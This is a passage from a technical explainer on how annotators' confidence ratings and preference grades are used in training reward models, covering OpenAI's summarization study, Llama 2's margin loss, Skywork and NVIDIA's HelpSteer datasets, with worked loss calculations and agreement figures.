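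Larger gaps can make the correct order easier to learn from limited data. Pukdee and colleagues generated answers with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and judged them with an existing reward model. With 16 candidates per prompt, 2,048 comparisons gave the same accuracy as 8,192 with two candidates, although they required generating twice as many answers. With many candidates, however, the data contain few comparisons between middling answers. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, two candidates outperformed eight by up to 10 percentage points, but this reversal did not appear with real prompts.

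The source of the candidate answers also affected accuracy. On a dataset about harmful responses, including more low-scoring answers improved accuracy, while including more high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. Pukdee and colleagues explain that mediocre answers widen the learned gap between harmful and acceptable ones. All these tests measured whether the reward model ranked answers in the right order, so they don't directly confirm the predicted sizes of the gaps.

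The size of the gaps matters when a developer trains a language model on the scores. If the two answers in the table's four-candidate case start out equally likely and β is 1, a gap of 2.1 would make the better answer about 8 times as likely as the other after training, and a gap of 7.2 would make it about 1,300 times as likely. The gaps differ only because the developer chose the losing answers differently.

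## The nine-point confidence scale in OpenAI's summarization study

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, published two years before InstructGPT, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. They asked annotators to rate their confidence in each comparison on a nine-point scale. The researchers checked these ratings against their own judgements, but trained the reward model only on which summary the annotator preferred.

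### Comparing summaries of Reddit posts

An earlier OpenAI project had shown how unreliable such judgements could be. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked annotators to pick the best of four summaries, because people had struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores in early trials. The researchers agreed with each other on about 60% of these choices and with the annotators on 46%, while random picks would have agreed 25% of the time.

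For the 2020 study, OpenAI trained its annotators, paid them by the hour and gave them regular feedback. Annotators first read two summaries without the post and wrote down what they took each to mean. This exposed ambiguities they might have missed if they had already read the post. They then compared the summaries and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better, with indifference at the midpoint.

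The reward model used the standard Bradley-Terry loss, so an annotator's slight leaning towards a summary counted as much as complete certainty. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), which reuses the published data, reports that the ratings are spread roughly evenly over the eight values other than 5. If the scale represented evenly spaced probabilities, from 50% at the midpoint to 100% at either end, the average confidence would be about 81%, but annotators agreed with the researchers only about 73% of the time. Some of that gap reflects the researchers' own inconsistency, but the ratings clearly needed checking before anyone could use them as soft labels.

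### A cut-off for each annotator

The researchers occasionally judged comparisons themselves, which let them check each annotator's confidence ratings. For each annotator, they looked for a cut-off on the scale above which they could expect 80% of the labels to match their own.

In the invented example below, confidence is the rating's distance from the scale's midpoint, so 4 is the highest confidence in either direction.

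| Confidence | Farid's agreement with researchers | Gwen's agreement with researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 65% | 60% |
| 3 | 75% | 70% |
| 4 | 85% | 80% |

If Farid and Gwen each use the four levels equally often, Farid agrees with the researchers on 80% of his 3s and 4s combined, so both levels pass. Gwen agrees on only 75% of hers, so only her 4s pass.

This is a calibration step because it ties reported confidence to an observed frequency. It also allows for differences in how labelers use the scale, which a single cut-off for everyone would not. But it only sorts labels into two groups and doesn't give each confidence level its own probability. Farid's 3s pass, although they agree with the researchers only 75% of the time.

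The cut-off also depends on which summaries people compare, because of the hard–easy effect. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Estimating the cut-off takes many shared judgements, because even with 100 labels above it, an observed agreement rate of 80% has a standard error of four percentage points.

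Stiennon and colleagues used the cut-offs to filter the validation set, the held-out comparisons they used to choose between reward models. Removing doubtful labels makes it easier to tell which model is better. Suppose one model always picks the summary the researchers would pick, and another does so 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the annotators'. On labels that match the researchers' choices 73% of the time, the models would score 73% and 68%. On labels that match 80% of the time, they would score 80% and 74%, a wider gap. But the filtered set is a weaker test of how well a model judges close pairs.

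### How often people agreed

Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement without regard to confidence, leaving out comparisons where either person was indifferent.

| People compared | Comparisons | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators | Training data | 72% |
| An annotator and a researcher | Training data | 73% (±3) |
| An annotator and a researcher | Summaries from one early model | 77% (±2) |
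| Two researchers | Summaries from the same early model | 73% (±4) |
| A majority of three annotators and a researcher | Training pairs with enough shared votes | 77% |

The researchers were an imperfect standard, since they agreed with each other no more often than annotators agreed with them. Their agreement rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed, so some of their disagreements may have come from details one of them had overlooked.

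On the pairs in the table's last row, a single annotator agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three annotators agreed with them 77% of the time. This improvement suggests that on many pairs people lean towards one summary without being unanimous, and a soft label could record that lean. If every pair were either obvious or a pure toss-up, a majority would agree with the researchers no more often than a single annotator. If instead everyone, including the researchers, independently picked the better summary 83% of the time on every pair, two people would agree 72% of the time and a majority of three would agree with a researcher 78% of the time, which is close to the observed 77%.

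OpenAI still usually collected only one label per pair, so that annotators could cover more pairs.

### Keeping the unsure votes

Stiennon and colleagues also tried filtering the training data by the confidence cut-offs. Low-confidence labels improved the reward model's accuracy less than high-confidence ones, but including them was better than leaving them out. Dropping the annotators who agreed least with others did not help either.

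Even a label that is right only 60% of the time moves the reward model in the right direction more often than the wrong one. Keeping such labels probably helped only a little, since doubling the training data raised accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points. The test compared only giving low-confidence labels full weight with giving them none. Because these labels were useful, but less so than high-confidence ones, an intermediate weight or a soft label might have worked better than either.

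Some developers still discard weak preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, where only one answer used stored information about them. Ten participants repeated their judgements three days later. They chose the same answer in 34 of 46 cases (74%) where they had first said "much better", and in 17 of 29 (59%) where they had said "slightly better". The researchers then developed and tested their reward model on only the "much better" pairs, which made up 291 of the 673 pairs with a stated preference.

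The evidence for that decision is weak. With so few repeats, the difference between 74% and 59% could easily be due to chance. The 59% is also further from random than it looks, because switching to "about the same" counted as a failure to repeat. That answer made up 18% of all judgements, so people answering at random in the same proportions would have chosen the same side again only about 41% of the time.

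*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses MultiPref, a dataset whose confidence labels run from "absolutely-confident" to "random-guess". It argues that self-reported confidence can be too noisy or incomplete to use as a filter, and instead gives less weight to comparisons with inconsistent votes or less reliable annotators.

### Training on split votes

Disagreement among annotators can also identify doubtful pairs. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) used the pairs in OpenAI's summarization data that more than one annotator had judged. The 22 votes on one pair, about a road trip across the United States, split 11 to 11, while all 22 votes on another pair went to the same summary.

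Gooding and Mansoor built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a balanced mixture of agreement levels, and one sampled at random. The mixed set produced the most accurate reward model on 1,267 held-out comparisons, and the low-agreement set produced the least accurate. When they used the reward models to train a small summarizer, the mixed set also led to the most overlap with human-written summaries, and the low-agreement set led to the least.

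In OpenAI's study, dropping unsure labels also made the training set smaller, so the harm could have come from having less data. In Gooding and Mansoor's study, all four sets were the same size, and replacing some high-agreement pairs with more contested ones still improved accuracy. They suggest that high-agreement pairs tend to have an obvious difference in quality, so a reward model trained only on them may learn superficial signs of a good summary. Training only on split votes is also a problem, because those labels are close to random.

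They also compared the reward models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| High agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mixed agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
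| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor conclude that a reward model learns different aspects of quality from data with different levels of agreement. The low-agreement set gives consistently poor results across the table, but the other differences are harder to interpret. They report that the random sample had nearly the same spread of agreement as the mixed set, yet its correlation with factual consistency was 0.69, compared with 0.35 for the mixed set. Something other than agreement, such as which posts were in each set, must have had a large effect.

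### Grades in other early projects

Other early projects also collected more than a simple choice, differing mainly in how they handled ties and weak preferences. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people compare one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. People could prefer either clip, call them equally good or say they couldn't compare them. The last two options separate a small difference in quality from a lack of confidence, which a single "no preference" button would combine.

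The training procedure also treated them differently. Christiano and colleagues left out pairs that people could not compare, and gave "equally good" pairs a soft label of 50%. For such a pair, the loss is

−½ log P(A over B) − ½ log P(B over A)

The loss for a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the reward gap is zero, and rises to 1.55 at a gap of 3 in either direction. Training on a tie therefore moves the two scores closer together.

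They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people can carelessly get even an obvious comparison wrong. This changes the predicted chance of a win from P to 0.9P + 0.05, which can never exceed 95%. If the reward model scores one clip 6 points higher than the other and a person picks the lower-scoring clip, the loss is about 3 instead of 6, so a stray click affects training less. But the 10% rate is the same for every pair, whereas a confidence rating could help identify the votes most likely to be mistakes.

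For OpenAI's *WebGPT*, a language model that searched the web to answer questions, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) had annotators compare answers on a five-level scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Each comparison took about ten minutes, and annotators also assessed the sources and the support for each claim. For training, the researchers merged "much better" with "better" and gave ties a soft label of 50%. They also trained the reward model to predict some of the annotators' other assessments, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy at predicting which answer people preferred.

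Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, collected ratings from 1 to 7 alongside comparisons, but did not use them in their main training. In a side experiment, a reward model trained to predict the ratings was about as accurate as one trained on the comparisons. This suggests the ratings were at least as useful as comparisons for ranking summaries, but it doesn't show whether they measure how far apart summaries are in quality. The best-of-N tests and OpenAI's test of low-confidence labels have the same limit.

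In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic went further than WebGPT by dropping every comparison with the weakest grade of preference and weighting the rest equally. This resembles the filtering that had hurt accuracy at OpenAI, but with the same cut-off for every annotator. An annotator who rarely used the weakest grade would lose few comparisons, however unsure they were. Agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators was about 63%, lower than in the summarization study.

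Bai and colleagues checked the reward gaps against vote frequencies. For a reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons, the share of pairs ranked correctly at each gap was close to the Bradley-Terry prediction. But the test comparisons came from the same filtered data. If annotators' weakest preferences are closer to chance, as the summarization results suggest, the model would probably have looked overconfident on all the pairs annotators saw.

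## Llama 2's four grades and its margin loss

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly used confidence ratings and grades to decide which comparisons to keep. Meta put grades into the reward model's loss when it trained the chat version of Llama 2, a family of language models that it released in July 2023. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) tested this change by training reward models with and without it.

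### Four grades

Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, saw answers from two versions of the model, and had to pick one of the answers. They then graded their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons this way over 14 weekly batches. Some were about helpfulness and others about safety, and Meta trained a separate reward model for each.

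The lowest grade covers both small differences and doubt. An annotator would use it for two pancake recipes that differ by a pinch of salt, and also for two long answers about tax law when they can't tell which is right. The reward gap should be near zero for the recipes, but it may need to be large for the tax answers, in a direction the annotator doesn't know. Christiano and colleagues had given people separate options for these two cases.

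The grades track how often a reward model agrees with the annotator. To measure this, Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch and counted how often the model gave the higher score to the answer the annotator had picked.

| Annotator's grade | Helpfulness model on helpfulness comparisons | Safety model on safety comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
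| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better/unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 64.5% |

Training with the grades doesn't explain this pattern, because a helpfulness model trained without them shows nearly the same decline, from 79.1% to 54.5%. Touvron and colleagues also found that annotators agreed with each other more often on pairs with clearer differences. When one annotator gives a high grade, others are therefore likely to prefer the same response. That makes the grade good evidence of confidence, but agreement doesn't show how much the difference matters, because annotators would agree as easily about an obvious spelling error as about dangerous medical advice.

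Over the weeks, as the model improved, the share of "negligibly better/unsure" grades rose sharply and the share of "significantly better" grades fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to annotators seeing more pairs of equally good answers. If annotators had graded each pair only relative to others they had recently seen, the shares should have stayed roughly constant, so the trend suggests that the grades kept at least some of their meaning over time. Meta also added new annotators and harder prompts along the way, which may have contributed to the trend.

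### Subtracting a margin

The margin loss for one comparison is

−log σ(d − m), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here d is the winner's score minus the loser's, and m is a margin that depends on the grade. The function σ turns a reward gap into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model, so a margin of 0 gives the ordinary loss. Meta wanted the reward model to score answers further apart when they differed more, and tried two sets of margins.

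| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better/unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small margins | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Large margins | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A margin of 3 gives a pair the same loss it would have without a margin if its gap were 3 points smaller. A gap of 3 therefore gives a loss of 0.69, the same as a tie without a margin, and the gap must reach 6 before the loss falls to 0.05.

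The margin also changes which pairs influence training most. The gradient that widens the gap d between a pair's two scores has size σ(m − d), where m is the margin. At a gap of 2, this size is 0.12 without a margin and 0.73 with a margin of 3, about six times as much. A "significantly better" pair that the reward model already ranks correctly by 2 points therefore still has a strong influence under the margin loss, though it would have little under the ordinary loss. It also influences training more than a pair with a low grade and the same gap.

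### What the margin does to calibration

Suppose 75% of annotators prefer A to B, and everyone gives the same grade whichever answer they choose. With d as A's score minus B's, the average loss is

−0.75 log σ(d − m) − 0.25 log σ(−d − m)

This is lowest when the pull from A's voters equals the pull from B's, which means 0.75 σ(m − d) = 0.25 σ(m + d). Solving for d gives

e^d = e^m × (1 + √(1 + 3e^(−2m)))

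Without a margin, the right-hand side is 3 and the best gap is log 3, or 1.10, which implies a 75% chance that A wins. The best gap rises to 1.78 with a margin of 1 and to 3.70 with a margin of 3. The table gives the best gap for several majorities, with the implied win rate in brackets.

| Share preferring A | No margin | Margin of 1 | Margin of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 (50%) | 0 (50%) | 0 (50%) |
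| 60% | 0.41 (60%) | 0.73 (68%) | 2.32 (91%) |
| 75% | 1.10 (75%) | 1.78 (86%) | 3.70 (98%) |
| 90% | 2.20 (90%) | 3.10 (96%) | 5.08 (99%) |

Under the ordinary loss, the gap between two responses' rewards is in log odds, and the votes determine its size. The margin m is in the same units, but a developer chose its values, such as 3 for "significantly better", without measuring them. For a 75% majority and a large margin, the best gap is close to m + 0.69, so it depends mostly on the developer's number rather than the votes. When the votes split evenly and both sides give the same grade, the best gap is zero whatever the margin.

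Meta's accuracy figures give a rough idea of what a measured value might be. The helpfulness model agreed with 80.7% of "significantly better" votes. If annotators agreed with each other equally often on those pairs, the matching gap would be 1.4. A margin of 3 would raise it to about 4.2, which implies 98% agreement. People may agree with each other more often than the reward model agrees with them, which would make 1.4 too low. Meta did not derive its margins from any such figure.

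The margin can also convey information about preference strength. Suppose half the annotators find A "significantly better" and the other half find B "slightly better". Training on votes alone would give a score gap of zero. With margins of 3 and 1, the gap that minimizes the loss is half the difference between them, or 1 point in A's favour. A developer who wants scores to reflect how much people care might welcome this. But a gap of 1 would normally mean that A wins 73% of votes, and here it wins half. After training with margins, a developer can't tell how much of a gap comes from the number of people who preferred an answer and how much from the strength of their grades.

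*Beyond Binary Preferences* objects that the margin loss is not based on a model of how people assign grades. For example, if σ(d − m) is read as a probability, two equally good answers with a margin of 1 would each win 27% of the time. The remaining 46% corresponds to no outcome, because Meta's annotators had to choose one of the two. The paper also points out that developers have to choose new margins whenever they change the number or definitions of the grades.

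### Extreme scores

Touvron and colleagues plotted the reward scores for their test answers and found that the margin had pushed the scores towards two extremes, and that larger margins had a stronger effect. They recommended further work on calibration because reinforcement learning methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) can be sensitive to changes in the distribution of scores. PPO trains the language model directly on the scores. If two answers start out equally likely and β is 1, a gap of 1.10 makes the better answer 3 times as likely as the other after training. A gap of 3.70 makes it 40 times as likely, although 75% of people prefer it in both cases.

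Dividing all the scores by a constant would make them less extreme, but it wouldn't restore their proportions, because the margin increases the score gaps for weak majorities by a larger factor than those for strong ones. Under the ordinary loss, the gap for a 60% majority is less than a fifth of the gap for a 90% majority. With a margin of 3 on both, it is nearly half.

Meta also compared reward scores with human quality ratings and described the result as good calibration. Three people rated the quality of each answer in a set on a seven-point scale, and Touvron and colleagues compared the ratings with the average reward score at each level. They concluded that the scores could be used to judge single answers as well as pairs. This is useful evidence that the scores are meaningful outside a particular comparison, but it doesn't test whether the gaps between scores match vote frequencies.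 Scores can rise with quality ratings and still overstate the size of every majority.

### Does more separation improve ranking?

Poor calibration matters less if a developer only needs the best answer from a set. For the early versions of Llama 2's chat model, Meta relied on rejection sampling, which trains the language model on the answers that the reward model picks by best-of-N sampling. The margin might help the reward model order answers correctly by pushing good and bad ones further apart. Meta measured the improvement on its helpfulness test set.

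| Annotator's grade | No margin | Small margins | Large margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better/unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

Margins raised accuracy most on "significantly better" pairs, by 1.3 percentage points with small margins and 1.6 with large ones. Overall accuracy rose by only 0.5 and 0.4 points, respectively. Compared with small margins, large margins raised accuracy by at most 0.3 points on the three higher grades and lowered it by 0.7 on the lowest. The lower grades weigh heavily in the overall figure because they are common. If all four grades had been equally frequent, the model without margins would have averaged about 65% instead of 62.5%.

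The overall gains are small enough that chance could account for much of them. With 1,000 comparisons from each of 14 batches, the test set would have had at most 14,000, giving each overall figure a standard error of at least 0.4 points. The differences between the three models are more precise than that, because all three were tested on the same comparisons. But Touvron and colleagues report only one result for each setting, so readers can't tell how much the figures would vary if Meta repeated the training.

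Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving the chat model. That is reasonable when the main danger is rewarding a bad answer. It is less clearly true for rejection sampling, because all the candidates come from the same model and the best few may be very similar. On similar pairs, the large margins did slightly worse than no margin. Meta did not publish a test of the answers each version of the reward model would select, so the benefit for rejection sampling can only be guessed from pairwise accuracy. The small margins look like the better compromise, since they brought most of the gain on clear pairs and distort the score gaps less.

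It is also unclear whether the grades produced the gain. Any margin makes training push the scores of the preferred and rejected responses further apart, and that alone might have helped. A version with the same margin on every pair would have distinguished these explanations, but the experiment didn't include one.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, tested fixed margins on a different dataset. They trained a 27-billion-parameter reward model on about 80,000 pairs with several losses and scored the results on RewardBench, a collection of comparisons with known winners. No alternative beat the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which averaged 93.8%. A hinge loss, which widens each gap until it reaches a fixed margin and then stops, averaged 93.3%. A loss that penalises the squared distance between the gap and a fixed margin averaged 92.3%. It did slightly better than the ordinary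 loss on safety and reasoning, but scored 90.2% on ordinary chat, compared with 95.8%. Forcing answers apart by a fixed amount therefore doesn't seem to improve ranking by itself, which makes it more plausible that the grades contributed to whatever gain Meta saw. But these losses have different shapes from Meta's, and some of the score differences are tiny.

### Llama 3 drops the margin

Meta removed the margin from the reward model's loss in Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes this to "diminishing improvements after data scaling" but doesn't publish the results. This may be because, with more votes on similar answers, a reward model can learn more from the votes alone about how much better one answer is than another, so the grades add less.

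For Llama 3, Meta's annotators still graded their preferences, now as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better". The lowest label no longer mentions being unsure, so it describes a small difference more clearly but leaves annotators who are unsure without a suitable label. Meta trained only on pairs with the top two grades and discarded the rest as too similar. Under Llama 2's large margins, the remaining pairs would have had a margin of either 3 or 2, so the margin would have varied little. This filtering may have made the margin less useful, although Meta doesn't mention this.

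Discarding the lower grades is a bigger step than dropping the margin. Llama 2's reward model was right on about 60% of "slightly better" pairs, which suggests that those votes contain some information, and OpenAI had found that its unsure labels improved accuracy on summaries. Meta had far more data, so losing some would hurt it less. It also asked some annotators to edit the winning answer, which produced a third version ranked above both originals. *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025), which describes a reward model for text and images, also excludes pairs of nearly equal quality and uses the ordinary loss on the rest.

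Lambert notes that most reward models are trained with the standard loss alone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still lists a margin as a common extension, but its formula uses the same value of m for every pair. A fixed margin changes the gaps between the scores of the two responses but carries no information about how strongly people preferred one to the other.

### Margins from a model

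Most public preference data have no grades, so several researchers have tried to get margins from a model. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (Qin, Feng and Yang, 2024) used GPT-4 to grade part of Anthropic's published comparisons on a four-level scale modelled on Llama 2's. Training with these margins raised accuracy from 64.3% to 65.6% on the pairs GPT-4 had graded, and from 60.8% to 61.7% on Anthropic's test set.

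These gains are slightly larger than Meta's, but the starting point was weak. In the same table, reward models based on Llama chat models reach about 72% on Anthropic's test set. The grades are also GPT-4's ratings of how much better one answer is than another. They could be useful if they reflect the same differences people notice, but higher accuracy at picking the preferred answer doesn't show that GPT-4 rates the size of those differences as people would.

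Qin and colleagues also propose a method that needs no judge. It calculates the average reward gap in each batch of training pairs and uses that average as the margin for every pair whose gap is below it. If a batch has four pairs with gaps of 0.2, 0.8, 1 and 6, the average is 2, so the first three pairs get a margin of 2 and the last gets none.

This nearly reverses Meta's approach. The two answers in the pair with a gap of 0.2 may be equally good, and Meta's annotators could have given them a margin of 0. Here the pair gets the same margin as the others below the average, and training pushes hardest on it because its gap is the smallest. As the gaps widen, the average rises, and so does the margin. Qin and colleagues treat wide gaps as a sign that a reward model can tell good answers from bad ones, and their more accurate models did have wider gaps. But a margin widens gaps by design, so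 wide gaps after training with one are weak evidence of greater accuracy.

Later methods also adjust the margin during training. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) argues that a reward model needs to learn the relative distance between answers as well as their order. *APLOT* (2025) criticises Llama 2's margins for relying on fixed numbers and extra annotation, and instead sets margins using optimal transport, a mathematical technique for comparing distributions. Margins that a model derives from ordinary votes may help it learn more from those votes, but they can't supply information about preference strength that annotators never recorded.

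The word "margin" can also mean a number that multiplies the loss. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes this method, which is behind INF-ORM, a reward model with 70 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged whether each winner was much better, better or slightly better, and the developers assigned these grades "margins" of 10, 3 and 1. This scaled loss gives some comparisons more weight, but if all the votes on a pair have the same grade, the best gap for a 75% majority remains 1.10.

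### Better votes and the plain loss

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared open reward models on seven benchmarks. Among the earlier models, INF-ORM had the highest average score, 73.8%. The paper's own eight models used only the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and had at most 8 billion parameters. The main 8-billion-parameter version averaged 85.8%, and an experimental version trained on more data averaged 88.6% and ranked first among open reward models on all seven benchmarks. A version with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 75.2%, slightly higher than INF-ORM, which is about 40 times as large.

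The models also did well at best-of-N selection, where a margin might have seemed most useful. On five sets of difficult tasks, the answers they picked generally kept improving as the number of candidates grew, except those picked by the 1.7-billion-parameter model on graduate-level science questions.

Because the training data differed so much, these results don't show that a margin would have made the new models worse. Liu and colleagues also looked at models that other developers had built from the earlier 27-billion-parameter Skywork model. None of those with modified losses beat the original on average, but the researchers caution that this may not hold for other families of models. The benchmarks mostly test whether the better answer gets the higher score, so a reward model can rank first on them even if the gaps between its scores are the wrong size.

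The largest improvements came from checking which answer was better. Liu and colleagues began with 40 million pairs and kept 26 million after human and automated checks. In tests on an earlier version of the data, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the initial model. In another experiment, they compared ways for people to check the votes, starting from a reward model with an average score of 71.0%. Annotators' corrections raised the score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, and by 3.2 points when they also had guidelines for each prompt, along with search engines and other AI models to help them verify facts and code.

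## How well HelpSteer's graded labels replicate

A grade such as "much better" is useful for training only if another annotator would give the same pair a similar grade. Checking this requires more than one vote per pair. NVIDIA has published two datasets with several graded votes on most pairs. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the second, which is more than four times as large.

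### Six grades and no tie

Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference rated two answers separately, then compared them on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The guidelines define each grade.

| Grade | Label | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| ±1 | Slightly better | The difference is minor or a matter of taste, and neither answer is more correct or follows the instructions better |
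| ±2 | Better | One answer is clearly better, but the other is still appropriate |
| ±3 | Much better | Only one answer is correct, or only one follows the instructions |

Wang and colleagues left out a tie option so that annotators would look closely at small differences instead of avoiding a choice. The guidelines told annotators who still saw no difference to prefer the shorter answer, though some wrote in their comments that the answers were equal. A separate option, "neither response is valid", covered pairs where both answers were so bad that picking a winner was pointless, such as two wrong answers to a question about the time in Singapore.

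These definitions are clearer than Llama 2's, whose lowest grade covered both small differences and uncertainty. Correcting a spelling error would usually earn a 1, and correcting dangerous medical advice a 3. But a correct answer to a trivia question would also earn a 3 over a wrong one, because the grade depends on the kind of flaw, not its consequences. Agreement between annotators also partly reflects how well they apply the same rules, and those rules may differ from their own preferences.

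### What the filter removes

Three to five annotators graded each pair. For the separate ratings, *HelpSteer2* started with three annotators and added two more if the first three helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points.

To turn the grades into one label, NVIDIA kept the three votes closest to each other and dropped the pair if those votes spanned more than 2 points. It then averaged the three and rounded to the nearest whole number. It excluded pairs that rounded to zero from training. The first two examples below come from *HelpSteer2-Preference*, and the other two are invented.

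| Votes | Three closest | Spread | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | 4 | 1.33 | Dropped for its spread |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | 2 | −0.33 | Rounds to 0, dropped |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | Kept, with a label of 2 |
| −3, −3, 2, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 3 | 1 | 2.33 | Kept, with a label of 2 |

The spread rule removed about 10% of pairs. Another 22% of the remainder rounded to zero, which left 7,118.

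Keeping only the closest votes protects a label from one careless annotator. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a single rating of 4 raises the average to 0.8 when the other four ratings are 0. But keeping only the closest votes can also hide disagreement. In the last row of the table, two of the five annotators thought the first answer was much better, but the final label uses only the other three votes, which all favour the second.

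NVIDIA measured agreement with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which divides the average squared difference between two annotators' grades by the average for grades paired at random, then subtracts the result from 1. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance gives 0. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw grades, so the squared differences were about half as large as chance would produce. Keeping the closest votes and applying the spread rule raised kappa to 0.843, and dropping the zeros raised it to 0.878. For HelpSteer3-Preference, it was 0.890 after similar filtering.

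Some of this increase is automatic, since the filter removes votes and pairs because they disagree. It never drops a pair because annotators disagree about strength, since three votes for the same answer span at most 2 points and so always pass. Votes for different answers pass the spread rule only if every vote is −1 or +1, and their average then rounds to zero, which excludes the pair from training. The votes behind each remaining label therefore all favour the same answer.

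Annotators can reach a high kappa by agreeing only on which answer is better. If they always favoured the same answer but chose at random between "slightly better", "better" and "much better", kappa would still be 0.86, or 0.77 if the step from −1 to +1 counts as one grade instead of two. The reported 0.878 is higher than both, but selecting the closest votes also raises kappa, so 0.878 is weak evidence that annotators agree about strength. The raw kappa of 0.489 is a better guide to how closely two annotators' grades match.

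Filtering also removes information that could help a reward model. In Gooding and Mansoor's study, including some contested pairs improved accuracy. Once every remaining pair has a unanimous vote, the Bradley-Terry loss has no minimum, as with single votes. NVIDIA's public files include the pairs that averaged zero, so developers can still train on those, but the files omit the pairs with wider splits.

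### Grades and separate ratings

The grades in HelpSteer2-Preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two answers' helpfulness ratings. Agreement on direction accounts for much of this figure too, but the strengths also match. The rating difference was one point for 58% of the slight preferences and three or four points for 93% of the strongest ones. Annotators gave the ratings just before the grades, so this shows that they were consistent within a task but not that they would give the same grade on another day.

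Among pairs with equal ratings, 45.5% still showed a preference. Wang and colleagues conclude that comparisons can reveal differences too small to show up in a five-point rating. The instructions and the filter could also have produced many of these preferences. Three annotators who saw no difference might all have followed the rule to choose the shorter answer. If they had instead chosen between −1 and +1 by coin flip, all three would have agreed 25% of the time. With five annotators, at least three of the flips would match, so the three closest votes would always be unanimous.

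HelpSteer2 averaged 3.41 annotators per sample. If every sample had either three or five, about one in five had five. Coin flips would then produce an apparent preference in about 40% of pairs, not far below 45.5%. This estimate is rough because pairs with equal ratings may have had a different mix, but it leaves little clear evidence of finer distinctions.

Slight preferences also went to the second answer more often than the first. Overall, the second answer won in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and slight preferences accounted for 3.7 points of that 5.1-point difference. The second answers also tended to get higher helpfulness ratings, so stronger models may have written more of them.

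The same grade may also mean different things in different datasets, so developers who combine datasets can't assume their grades are equivalent. In HelpSteer3-Preference, grades for general, science and programming questions cluster around −2 and +2, while grades for non-English questions cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI, which managed annotators for the first three groups, may have trained them to give stronger judgments, or that the non-English questions were easier. But Scale AI also managed the annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference, where grades cluster around zero, so the choice of company can't explain the whole difference unless its training changed.

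### Why annotators disagree

Filtering out disagreement would lose little useful information if the disagreement came mainly from carelessness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined whether it does in *Diverging Preferences*, using HelpSteer2's annotations from before filtering. They used the separate ratings rather than the grades, and treated a difference of one point as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one.

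HelpSteer's annotators favoured different answers in 24% of pairs, even after the researchers set aside pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. In 15% of pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. In MultiPref, where four annotators compared each pair directly, the figures were 39% and 11%.

The researchers then read contested pairs and recorded possible causes. A pair could have several.

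| Cause of disagreement | HelpSteer2 | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 44% | 38% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 32% | 20% |
| Errors in an answer | 24% | 14% |
| Unclear request | 22% | 20% |
| Aesthetic taste | 22% | 14% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

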